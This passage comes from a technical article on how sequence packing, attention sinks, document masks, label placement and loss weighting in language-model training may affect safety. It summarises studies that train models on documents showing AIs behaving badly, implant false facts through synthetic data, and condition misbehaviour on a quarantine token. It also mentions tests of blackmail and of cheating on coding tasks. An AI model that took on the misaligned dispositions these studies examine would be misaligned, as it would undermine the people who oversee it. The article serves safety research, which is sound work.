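| 2 | 63.74% | 11.09% |
| 4 | 64.63% | 13.40% |
| 6 | 62.85% | 20.65% |
| 8 | 62.07% | 27.69% |
| 10 | 57.73% | 47.40% |

Packing up to about four articles together helped. With ten, the model gave the wrong content for nearly half of the articles it named correctly, perhaps because it had blended them. The decline was much milder on the other dataset, where accuracy peaked at 76.86% with six articles and was 76.15% with ten, compared with 69.84% with one. The share of recalled articles with wrong content rose from 1.32% with four articles to 4.90% with ten, but remained below the 9.15% with one.

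Attention between articles accounts for much of the gain. Without it, packing two articles gave 61.18% accuracy rather than 63.74%, and a second run with larger batches gave 60.29%, almost the same as no packing (60.07%). The articles also had to be regrouped for each pass through the data, because keeping the same groups lowered accuracy to 56.95%, below the result for single articles. Packing also required more training. With four articles per sequence, the model had to process 2.8 million articles before its loss settled, compared with 1.6 million for single articles.

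These findings are compatible because the neighbouring documents and the tests differ. A random neighbour almost never helps the model predict the current document, so it mostly adds noise. A related neighbour sometimes helps, and it gives the model practice at combining sources, which HotpotQA tests. The multi-hop study is close to a best case for related packing, because the articles that shared a sequence in training were the ones the model later had to recall together. Ordinary pretraining has no list of which documents will be needed together. A document mask is therefore the safer default for general web text, and related packing is worth trying when the model will mostly have to combine documents.

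### Attention sinks and the start token

Start tokens also matter because, in most large language models, many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of the sequence, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

In the formula above, a head's weights have to sum to 1 even when no visible token is relevant, so the head needs somewhere to put weight where it will have almost no effect. The first token is visible from every later position, and the model learns to give it a very small $v_j$. If 90% of a head's weight goes to a token that contributes almost nothing, the head's output shrinks to about a tenth of its usual size.

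In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe an attention head in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. They argue that such sinks stop a deep model from blending its tokens together until they become hard to tell apart. As evidence, they showed that changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", affected much more of the model when the start token was missing. Larger models also have more sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads with a very strong sink was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

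Attention sinks form during pretraining. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small models and saw sinks appear after one to two thousand steps. When they put a fixed token in second or third place in every sequence, the sink moved there. When they replaced the attention formula with one whose weights need not sum to 1, no sink formed in models of up to a billion parameters, and performance was about the same. Later chat training barely changes the pattern. Their sink measure was 99.0% for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 98.9% for the chat version.

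The packing experiment by Barbero and colleagues shows how much a model can come to depend on the start token. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048, and varied the mask and where they placed the start token. Then they measured the loss on new text with and without a start token.

| Start token in training | Document mask | Loss with start token | Loss without |
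|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| First in every sequence | No | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| None | Yes | – | 2.67 |
| Before every document | Yes | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| First in every sequence | Yes | 2.67 | 7.78 |

(In the first row, the end token stood in for a start token.)

When every training sequence began with the start token, removing the token after training raised loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which takes perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. The share of attention heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero. When the token came before every document instead, removing it raised loss by only 0.01. The likely reason is that cutting a document can make a training sequence begin in the middle of it, so this model had been trained on some sequences that didn't start with the token.

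Much larger models can be more robust to losing the start token. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed it from Llama 3.1 8B, and loss on short texts rose only from 2.66 to 2.79. The sink weakened in the first two layers but was back to normal from the third. In Mistral 7B, the sink fell from 87% of heads to 2%, yet loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding window, which limits each token to recent text. The start token soon falls outside this window during training, so the model has to learn other ways to switch heads off.

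Llama can rebuild its sink because the first position is recognisable without any special token. The first token can attend only to itself, while every later token averages over several others, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. Peng and colleagues model this with vectors of length 1 that share a common direction to a degree $\alpha$. If a token spreads its attention with weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the result is

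$$\alpha^2 + (1 - \alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token, the single weight is 1, so the squared length is 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and equal weights on 64 tokens, it is $0.25 + 0.75/64 \approx 0.26$. Real attention is less even, so the difference is smaller. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at token index 64. The following layers amplify this difference into a large, nearly constant vector, which becomes the sink.

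The same mechanism should operate at every document boundary when attention is masked between documents, because the first token of each document can then attend only to itself. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which preventing a mid-sequence token from attending to earlier tokens was enough to create an attention sink at that position.

Training with a start token seems to make little difference. Peng and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with and without one, and the averages over six benchmarks were 58.1% and 58.2%. It does matter whether the finished model is used the way it was trained. A missing start token can do much more harm than an accidental second one, which added 0.02 to the loss of Llama 3.1 8B.

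None of these experiments measured refusal or obedience. A model with a perplexity of 1,900 would be useless at both, but a small degradation such as Llama's could affect safety behaviour more or less than it affects general text, and nobody seems to have checked. Sinks also make attention maps harder to interpret. Heavy attention to the beginning of a conversation may be attention to the start token, which doesn't show whether the system prompt right after it has any influence.

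### Do unrelated neighbours teach a model to ignore its system prompt?

When a training sequence contains randomly chosen documents and no mask blocks attention between them, much of the earlier text is useless for predicting the current token. A model trained on such sequences might learn to give earlier text little weight in general. This would affect the system prompt most, because it is the earliest text in a conversation.

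Several results fit this idea. Shi and colleagues found that related neighbours improved scores by a relative 16% on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, where the prompt conflicts with what the model has memorised. In Ding and colleagues' ablation, the mask alone added 1.8 points on the same two tests. Zhao and colleagues gave their models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models trained with a mask or related neighbours tended to do better than the others when that passage came at the beginning or in the middle.

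But random neighbours seem to make a model worse at selecting the relevant earlier text, rather than making it give all earlier text less weight, so "ignoring" may be the wrong description. Zhao and colleagues placed 256 tokens of an unrelated document before a new one and measured how much attention the new document's tokens gave to the old. Even at the new document's 256th token, the share was 45% to 52%, about what it would be if the model spread its attention evenly. These figures overstate the problem, since the old document includes the first token of the sequence, which probably draws some of that attention as a sink. Still, models trained with a mask gave the unrelated text a smaller share than models trained without one.

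The distinction matters for safety because a model that ignores earlier text would fail to follow its system prompt even in a short, clean conversation. A model that selects poorly would follow the system prompt there but lose track of it once the context fills up with irrelevant material, and it might also be too easily influenced by a web page it has fetched. Another reason to doubt the simple version of the conjecture is that an end token separates irrelevant text from the current document in pretraining, whereas a system prompt belongs to the same conversation as the reply. A model can therefore learn to discount text before the boundary without discounting its system prompt.

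There is good evidence that packing randomly chosen documents into the same training sequence weakens a model's use of context. This evidence bears only indirectly on system prompts, and it is conjecture that such packing makes a finished assistant follow its system prompt less reliably. These comparisons used only base models of at most 13 billion parameters, and later training may remove the difference.

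A proper test would continue pretraining one base model in three ways: with random neighbours and no mask, with random neighbours and a mask, and with related neighbours and no mask. The text, token count and later chat training would be the same for all three, with several runs of each. Researchers would then measure system-prompt adherence while separately varying conversation length and the amount of irrelevant material. A drop in adherence with length alone would support ignoring, while a drop mainly with irrelevant material would support poor selection.

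### Do end tokens teach a model to discard what came before?

This second conjecture has a more specific mechanism. Without a mask, the model can see the text before an end token, but that text is almost always unrelated to what follows, so the model should learn to treat the token as a signal to ignore the earlier text.

Zhao and colleagues found that base models do learn this to some extent. When they replaced the end token between two unrelated documents with a line break, perplexity rose by 13.5% to 15.3% for the three models trained without a mask, and the share of attention on the unrelated document rose by 3.4% to 4.6%. For the model trained with a mask, both fell by less than 1%. The end token is therefore a useful signal to models trained without a mask, but it only slightly reduces their attention to earlier text. It may help largely by marking the start of a new document with a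 new subject and style. A model trained with a mask can't learn the signal, because no token after the boundary can see the end token before it.

The risk for an assistant arises if its chat template ends each message with the same token that ended documents in pretraining. The system prompt would then be followed by a token that used to signal that earlier text no longer matters. Fine-tuning probably overrides most of this association, since replies in ordinary conversations depend on earlier messages. Whether it does so completely is unknown, especially for system prompts that the fine-tuning data seldom tests. Any effect on system-prompt adherence or persona stability is conjecture.

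Testing this conjecture would take fairly little compute. Researchers could fine-tune the same base model with two templates, identical except that one closes messages with the pretraining end token and the other with a new token, and compare system-prompt adherence. They could then repeat this with a base model pretrained with a document mask. If the conjecture is right, reusing the end token should reduce adherence only in the model pretrained without the mask. Inserting an end token after the system prompt of a finished model would take even less compute, but any unfamiliar token there might disturb the model, so the experiment would need a second unfamiliar token as a control.

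## Keeping labels and warnings with the text they describe

Some training documents contain text that a developer wants the model to learn about but not imitate, such as a story about an AI that deceives its owners or insecure code in a security lesson. The usual safeguard is a label, often a line at the top that marks the text as fiction or as an example of what to avoid. If the document is split after that line, the rest enters another training sequence without the label, and the model learns to predict that text as if it were ordinary.

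Suppose a 1,000-token story opens with a 20-token notice that everything in it is invented, and the developer uses concatenate-then-split with a limit of 2,048 tokens. If other documents fill the first 1,500 positions in the sequence, the remaining 548 hold the notice and 528 tokens of plot. The other 452 tokens of the story go into the next sequence, where attention can't reach the notice.

If the story is equally likely to start at any position, the chance of a cut is 999/2,048, or 49%. On average, about 24% of the story's tokens are separated from the notice. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, these figures fall to 6% and 3%. Best-fit packing would keep this story whole, but with a 2,048-token limit it would have to split a 5,000-token story. The sequence with the notice holds at most 2,048 tokens, so at least 2,952 of the story's tokens, or 59%, would be in sequences without it.

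A label at the end of a document is never in context when the model predicts the text above it, even if the document stays whole. If a cut separates the label from that text, the model loses a training example of writing a correction after an error.

All this affects safety only if documents can change a model's dispositions and if labels influence what the model learns from them.

### Can documents change dispositions?

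Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. One model got ordinary data, and another got ordinary data with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles and film plots, in which an AI had a chance to misbehave. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

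The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Tice and colleagues had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these scenarios, which came from articles and similar sources. They held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to test whether any effect would generalise. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

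| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a large effect that carried over to the textbook scenarios, while the misaligned documents had a small effect that did not.

Post-training reduced the difference but did not remove it. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Adding the aligned documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% against 13.2% after post-training).

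Each condition had only one pretraining run, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting over a long task. The aligned models also lost an average of 2 to 4 points in general ability.

Cutting could matter for these documents even though they have no warning labels. Many of the aligned ones describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and then rejects it, and a cut could put the rejection in a different sequence. The synthetic documents averaged about 740 tokens, so concatenating them and splitting every 2,048 tokens would cut roughly a third of them.

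OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test of the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using maths, code and question answering, but left out safety training because that could have interfered with the comparison.

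On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though closer together. The pattern disappeared on less similar tests. In five of seven chat evaluations, the copies with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. Of the other two, the aligned copy did better on one, a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned copy did better on the other, a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On all seven, both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. On agentic tests, which included coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

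The two studies agree where they used the same test, so documents probably can change how a model answers questions that resemble them. OpenAI's result makes it doubtful that this kind of document changes behaviour more broadly in a model with extensive reasoning training. Other kinds of documents, or larger amounts, might still do so, and OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may be too few.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (July 2026) found that amount and timing both mattered. It tested six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy trained on a different kind of text for a final 500 million tokens, then had the same fine-tuning and preference training. After fine-tuning, all six refused harmful requests at similar rates. Preference training, which rewarded helpfulness, then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the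 copy that had finished on web text and by 24.0 in the copy that had finished on safety text. These are averages over three runs of the later stages. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic produced a similar gap, lowering the rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points.

Safety text gave more protection when it came last in training. Two models were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On the harmful prompts in XSTest, a test set that also includes harmless ones, refusal fell by 34.8 points in the model that finished on safety text and by 50.7 points in the one that finished on web text. The protection also shrank as the final window became a smaller share of training, from 9.1 points when the window equalled about 1% of earlier pretraining to about 0.5 points when it equalled 0.01%. If the o4-mini-sized model had been trained on trillions of tokens, the share made up by OpenAI's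 documents was closer to 0.01% than to 1%.

The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and classifier scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the outputs were. The benefit is therefore better described as more persistent refusal than as better judgement.

This safety text included harmful requests and unsafe draft answers along with critiques. Another copy of the model, trained on text about norms and AI conduct, had no consistent protection, even though that text contained more refusal language. Keeping bad examples next to their corrections might explain the difference, but the researchers never tested the drafts without the critiques.

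### Does an intact label control what a model learns?

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on clean code mixed with material about insecure code, and varied how that material was framed. He then had the model write ordinary programs, such as database queries, and counted how many outputs contained the vulnerabilities.

| Fine-tuning data | Insecure outputs |
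|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |
| Passing references to vulnerabilities | 23.3% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities, no code | 33.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Insecure code without warnings | 83.3% |

The warnings made no significant difference. All the rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each condition had 30 outputs, of which 23 were insecure with warnings and 25 without. A comparison that small could easily miss a moderate benefit, since even 18 insecure programs against 25 would not have been significant on the same test.

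Every output from the model trained on insecure code with warnings contained the warning. The model had learned the warning and the insecure code as one pattern and produced both for users who wanted a working program, which suggests that the warnings were part of the text it learned to write. A warning that stays in context but doesn't count toward the loss might have a different effect, but Enkhbayar didn't test that.

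Enkhbayar also looked for a cause inside a different small model, Gemma-2-2B. A feature associated with code execution was about as active when the model produced insecure code with warnings as without them, and much less active for secure code. This is consistent with a model representing warning about something and doing it in overlapping ways, but it doesn't show that the overlap caused the behaviour in Llama.

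Labels at the top of documents did little better in *Believe It or Not* (2025), which trained models on synthetic documents to make them accept false facts. The researchers added disclaimers to the documents, ranging from a plain statement that the text was false to several sentences identifying the false parts. Models easily spotted the disclaimers when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy. Yet training on the documents still implanted the false facts, and the disclaimers weakened the effect only for egregious ones. These results concern factual beliefs, and disclaimers may affect dispositions differently.

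O'Brien and colleagues had more success by teaching the model what a label meant before using it. They created a "quarantine token" and trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. According to these documents, an AI may misbehave when the token is present and behaves normally otherwise. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the system prompt. They then tested the model without the token.

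| Model | System prompt in the test | Bad advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quarantine documents | Neutral | 49% | 41% |
| Quarantine documents | Neutral | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine documents | Mentions "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Quarantine documents | Mentions "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine documents | Mentions "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

(The last column averages six tests.)

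With a neutral prompt, the documents more than halved both kinds of misbehaviour. Both models had the same wording in their system prompts during the harmful fine-tuning, so that wording alone can't explain the improvement. However, none of the prompts in the table contains the quarantine token, and the ordinary word "quarantine" removed nearly all the benefit. The model had linked its bad behaviour to a range of loosely related cues rather than to the token.

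Inoculation prompting is a simpler alternative to the quarantine method. It uses an ordinary system prompt with an explicit request for harmful advice during the harmful fine-tuning, then omits that prompt when the model is used. It reduced bad advice more than the quarantine documents did and performed about equally on the other tests. The quarantine method also gave no consistent benefit in a 30-billion-parameter model and mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter model.

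Adding more quarantine documents eventually increased misalignment. In a separate set of runs, the rates were 26% for bad advice and 19% for other misalignment with 300 million tokens of these documents, and 38% and 26% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the examples of misbehaviour may come to outweigh the condition attached to them, and cite earlier work in which models struggled to learn negated and conditional statements from documents. Enkhbayar's warnings may have failed for a similar reason.

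### Labels that survive a cut

One way to protect labels from cutting is to spread them through the text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, marked unsafe text with a warning token at random positions amounting to 5% of its length. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes this as a 5% chance at each position. The probability that a fragment of $n$ tokens contains no warning is then

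$$0.95^n$$

The chance that a fragment contains no marker is 36% at 20 tokens but 0.6% at 100. Cutting a document into sequences of ordinary length would therefore leave almost no long passage unmarked.

The warnings seemed to help. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.7-billion-parameter models on school maths, which often weakens refusal, and then sent them harmful requests. The attack success rate was about 8% when the warning tokens had been present in pretraining and about 30% when they had appeared only in instruction tuning. The tokens were designed to work with a generation method that discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a warning. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokens are much less effective without this method.

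Another approach is to make the label unnecessary. Maini and colleagues also rewrote unsafe web text so that each sentence would be safe on its own, which should keep the text fairly safe if it is cut. Adding the rewritten text lowered the attack success rate after maths fine-tuning from 38.8% to 33.6%. Training only on the safest text raised it to 43.8%, so deleting everything that needs a label isn't clearly safer.

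Li and colleagues instead added a safety verdict after each segment of up to 100 words. They put an end token after every "unsafe" verdict so that the model would learn to stop there. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. A cut at the end of a sequence can separate only the last segment from its verdict. If 100 words make about 130 tokens, at most about 6% of a sequence lacks its verdict.

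Unlike a warning at the top, these verdicts come after the text, so they can't change the context in which the model first learns it. They train the model to judge what it has just written and stop if the verdict is "unsafe". After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model's attack success rate was 7%, compared with more than 75% for two models without the verdicts. But this result depended on mixing a few of the original training examples into the harmful data and on changing the chat template to prompt a verdict. Without both measures, the rate was 79.5%.

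Neither study shows that frequent placement caused the improvement. Maini and colleagues tested different amounts of tagging (5% worked better than 3% or 10%) but did not compare scattered tags with a single label at the top. Li and colleagues compared their model with one from Maini and colleagues, but the two models differed in training data and post-training as well as label placement.

### How much harm is a cut likely to do?

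No experiment found so far has varied only whether a cut separates documents from their labels, so the claim that this separation affects a model's dispositions is conjecture.

Indirect evidence suggests that losing labels and warnings often has only a small effect. Enkhbayar's comparison is an extreme case, because one model was trained on the insecure code with every warning in place and the other on the same code with none. If losing all the warnings raised the rate only from 76.7% to 83.3%, losing some of them when documents are cut should usually matter less. A story about a misbehaving AI that has lost its "fiction" label should resemble the misaligned documents from Tice and colleagues. Those documents had little effect before post-training, and neither Tice and colleagues nor OpenAI found a consistent harmful effect afterwards.

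The risk is greater when a label influences learning, as the quarantine token does. O'Brien and colleagues required each document to mention the token at least once, so a cut could leave a passage of misbehaviour without it. The model would then train on the same conduct both with and without the token, which could weaken the association between them everywhere.

Keeping labels attached is still sensible, because copying a 20-token notice onto every piece of a long document takes only about 1% of each 2,048-token sequence. Given Enkhbayar's result, it may be wise to leave the notice out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to write it. But a model trained with every label preserved may still imitate the labelled text, so rewriting is a better safeguard than a notice for material that would do real harm if the model copied it.

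An experiment on separating text from its label would need three versions of the same documents. The first would keep each document whole, with its label at the top. The second would cut each document in two, leaving the latter half without the label. The third would make the same cut but copy the label to the latter half. Cutting also removes other context, so comparing the first two versions would combine the effect of losing the label with the general harm from truncation. Comparing the second and third would isolate the label's effect.

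## Packing conversations for fine-tuning and weighting each answer

Fine-tuning examples can differ in length by a factor of a hundred, according to *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), a report on a text-and-image model. A refusal may be one sentence long, while a coding session runs to many thousands of tokens. Developers must decide how to fit such examples into training sequences and how much each should count in the loss. In measurements so far, packing mostly affects speed and general performance. Weighting could have a large effect on how readily a model refuses, but the evidence is incomplete.

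### Padding, packing and two kinds of mask

Suppose a batch has three conversations of 100, 300 and 600 tokens. With padding, each gets its own training sequence, and the software fills the shorter two up to 600 tokens. This takes 1,800 positions, of which 800 are filler. With packing, all three fit into one sequence of 1,000 tokens.

Without a document mask, the third conversation can then draw on the system prompts, questions and answers of the first two.

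The loss mask is independent of the document mask, and tokens excluded from the loss stay in context. If a developer leaves system prompts out of the loss and uses no document mask, the system prompt of the first conversation in a packed sequence can still influence the answer in the third.

Padding tokens should be masked from attention and excluded from the loss. Some developers reuse the end marker as the padding token. A loss mask that drops every padding token then also drops the end marker that closes each answer, so the model is not trained to stop.

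### Comparisons of packing and padding

Yu and colleagues tested each method with and without a loss mask, using the base version of Gemma 2B and sequences of 2,048 tokens. In the table, the general score is the average across reasoning, maths and knowledge tests. The chat score is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to GPT-3.5's.

| Conversations | Method | Tokens in the loss | General score | Chat score |
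|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Padding | All | 42.49 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | Padding | Answers only | 43.62 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | Packing | All | 47.95 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | Packing | Answers only | 48.34 | 5.2 |
| 1.6 million | Packing | All | 47.14 | 3.9 |
| 1.6 million | Packing | Answers only | 53.80 | 8.8 |

Fine-tuning with padding lowered the model's general score below the base model's 46.51. Yu and colleagues suspect that the padded models overfitted to the chat template, because every training sequence began with the same tokens. The loss mask had little effect with 10,000 conversations but a large effect with 1.6 million.

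*Packing Analysis* covers more models and data. It compares padding with two kinds of packing on Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, computing the loss only on answers and limiting sequences to 4,096 tokens. "Random packing" is concatenate-then-split applied to conversations, so a question can end one sequence and its answer begin the next. "Greedy packing" sorts conversations by length and keeps them whole where they fit. Training apparently used no document mask, only end tokens to separate conversations.

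Greedy packing had a higher average than padding over six benchmarks in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.4 points. The paper concludes that the advantage grows with model size, but with 652,000 conversations it was larger for the smaller model (1.9 points against 0.9). The benchmark closest to system-prompt adherence is IFEval, which checks whether replies obey explicit instructions such as a minimum length:

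| Model | Conversations | Padding | Random packing | Greedy packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 69,000 | 56.01% | 51.57% | 57.12% |
| 8B | 326,000 | 41.77% | 42.51% | 46.40% |
| 8B | 652,000 | 51.36% | 50.28% | 52.68% |
| 8B | 1.2 million | 48.39% | 49.54% | 51.57% |
| 70B | 69,000 | 51.76% | 61.00% | 64.33% |
| 70B | 326,000 | 47.32% | 47.29% | 53.05% |
| 70B | 652,000 | 52.19% | 52.43% | 53.60% |
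| 70B | 1.2 million | 54.33% | 55.90% | 56.82% |

Greedy packing performed best every time. Its lead over random packing fits Ding and colleagues' finding that cutting documents during pretraining made a model worse at using context. The comparison with random packing is the better evidence of the two, because the two methods needed similar numbers of training steps in most runs.

Packing's lead over padding is harder to interpret. Both this study and the one by Yu and colleagues used the same number of sequences per batch and the same learning rate for padding and packing. A packed sequence holds several conversations, so the packed models took fewer steps, each on more data. With 69,000 conversations, the 70B model took 2,943 steps with padding and 741 with greedy packing. The padded models may have done worse because they trained too long or because the learning rate suited them badly.

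Training the 70B model on 1.2 million conversations took about 51 hours with padding and 8 with greedy packing.

*Packing Analysis* also reports that packing hurt a Llama 3 8B model trained on 200,000 single-question conversations, significantly lowering its maths score on a test with worked examples in the prompt. The paper suggests that packed single questions look like one long conversation in which the earlier turns are useless, so the model learns to use context less. Adding a small share of real multi-turn conversations (between 1/40 and 1/20) fixed the problem. However, the paper found no such drop with another single-question dataset, so the effect may depend on data quality.

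Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold Filtering Packing for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran every method five times, which makes small differences easier to judge. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, code and maths. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Chat win rate | Code (HumanEval) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 51.2% | 38.4% | 61.8% |
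| Random packing, no document mask | 51.7% | 37.8% | 62.1% |
| Random packing, document mask | 52.4% | 37.8% | 62.5% |
| Packing, equal weight per conversation | 51.2% | 38.4% | 60.9% |
| Related conversations together | 54.1% | 42.7% | 66.7% |

Random packing in this study joined conversations at random up to the length limit. The first three methods differed by at most 1.2 points on any test, for all three models. This suggests that the larger gains in the other two studies came partly from the number of training steps, although those studies also used different data and training setups.

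The last row shows the method Dong and colleagues propose. It puts conversations with similar instructions close together, much as Shi and colleagues did with documents, but skips any that are too similar to the last few. It uses no document mask. Some improvement on the maths test is unsurprising, because its prompt includes four solved problems and so resembles a pack of related problems. Scores on the coding test also improved, even though its prompt has no such examples.

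None of these three studies measured refusal, persona stability or instruction priority, and Yu and colleagues leave safety evaluation to future work. Dong and colleagues come closest, with a test of fairness in classifying comments as toxic. They measured the gap in error rates between comments that mention Black people and other comments. With four examples in the prompt, grouping related comments without regard to race gave a gap of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for padding. Balancing the two groups within each pack lowered it to 0.04. Which examples share a sequence can therefore affect fairness, but whether it also affects refusal is unknown.

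### Two ways to average the loss

A batch contains $C$ conversations. Conversation $c$ has $n_c$ answer tokens, and $\ell_{c,t}$ is the loss on its answer token $t$. One rule averages over all answer tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{t}\ell_{c,t}}{\sum_{c} n_c}$$

The other averages within each conversation first, then over conversations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conversation}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\left(\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t}\ell_{c,t}\right)$$

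In a batch of 40 refusals of 25 tokens each and 60 ordinary answers of 600 tokens each, the refusals total 1,000 tokens and the answers 36,000. Refusals therefore carry 2.7% of the weight (1,000/37,000) under the token average and 40% under the conversation average.

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on another model for text and images, puts both rules into one formula, with an intermediate option. Each conversation gets a weight proportional to $n_c^{\alpha}$:

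| Rule | $\alpha$ | Weight of one answer relative to one refusal | Refusals' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token average | 1 | 24 | 2.7% |
| Square root | 1/2 | 4.9 | 12.0% |
| Conversation average | 0 | 1 | 40.0% |

Packing can accidentally change the weighting rule. Suppose the software averages the loss within each training sequence and then across sequences. With padding, each sequence holds one conversation, so this gives the conversation average. With packing, each sequence mixes long and short answers, so the result is close to the token average. In this example, a developer who turned on packing to save time would cut the refusals' weight from 40% to about 3% without changing the data or the loss code.

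*Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) already described code that corrects for this by separating the losses of packed texts and dividing each text's loss by its number of predicted tokens. *LongAlign* (2024), on fine-tuning for long inputs, applies the same correction to conversations. It gives every answer token a weight of $1/n_c$, where $n_c$ is the number of answer tokens in the conversation, and also uses a document mask.

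Developers disagree on which rule is better, largely because they want different things from their models. *LongWriter* (2024), which trains models to write more than 10,000 words, reports that the conversation average made long outputs worse because each token in a long answer counted for too little. It uses the token average instead. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* warns that the conversation average encourages short answers, and uses square-root weighting. *Youtu-VL 2.0* reports using the token average at shorter context lengths and square-root weighting at 256,000 tokens. The same choice arises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to that stage, warns that changing this one line of code can make a model concise or long-winded.

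*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model with 120 billion parameters, describes fine-tuning with both rules in turn. The first stage used the token average to build strong reasoning, but this stage on its own made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. NVIDIA therefore added a second stage with the conversation average, so that long outputs would no longer dominate the loss. The model recovered on those tasks and kept its reasoning ability.

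The second stage also doubled the length of the packed sequences from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, halved the batch size from 64 sequences to 32 and added longer data. These changes may also have contributed to the recovery. NVIDIA's safety data include refusals with brief explanations. Because these are short outputs, the second stage probably gave them more weight, but the report gives no refusal results from before and after the switch.

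Neither rule helps when the important tokens are a small part of a long answer. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) deals with models that reason at length about a request and then output a safety label. The reasoning and formatting tokens dominate the loss, so the label contributes very little. Averaging over conversations doesn't change that, because the label is still a tiny part of the answer. The researchers instead average the loss separately for each part of the output. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before a one-line refusal could have the same problem.

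### A small weight can have a large effect

The 2.7% and 40% above are shares of the weight in the loss. Shares of the loss itself can be quite different, because some tokens are much harder to predict than others. Training updates the model using the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment each token contributes, and its distribution can differ from those of both the weight and the loss.

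If the model gives the correct token a probability $p$, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$. The size of the loss gradient on the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.01 when $p = 0.99$ and 0.95 when $p = 0.05$.

A model that is about to comply with a harmful request might give the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and, once that token is in place, give each of the other 24 tokens a probability of 0.99. The first token then supplies 0.95 of a total push of 1.19, or about 80%. In the batch above, its weight is 1/37,000 under the token average and about 15 times as much, 1/2,500, under the conversation average.

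Real training data show a similar pattern. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that in short answers, the first token and the end marker consistently have a high loss. The end marker is hard to predict because the model has mostly trained on longer answers and so predicts more text. Long answers have high-loss tokens too, but their many other tokens lower the average. Short answers therefore have a higher average loss and larger gradients. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds much the same in long reasoning examples, where a minority of high-loss tokens provides most of the training signal.

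Gradients also have directions. Forty refusals that begin with nearly the same words push the model in nearly the same direction, while answers on sixty unrelated subjects partly cancel out. As an extreme case, let each conversation's average gradient have length 1, with all the refusals pointing the same way and all the answers at right angles to each other. Under the token average, each answer counts 24 times as much as a refusal, so the combined lengths are

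$$\text{refusals: } 40 \qquad \text{answers: } 24\sqrt{60} \approx 186$$

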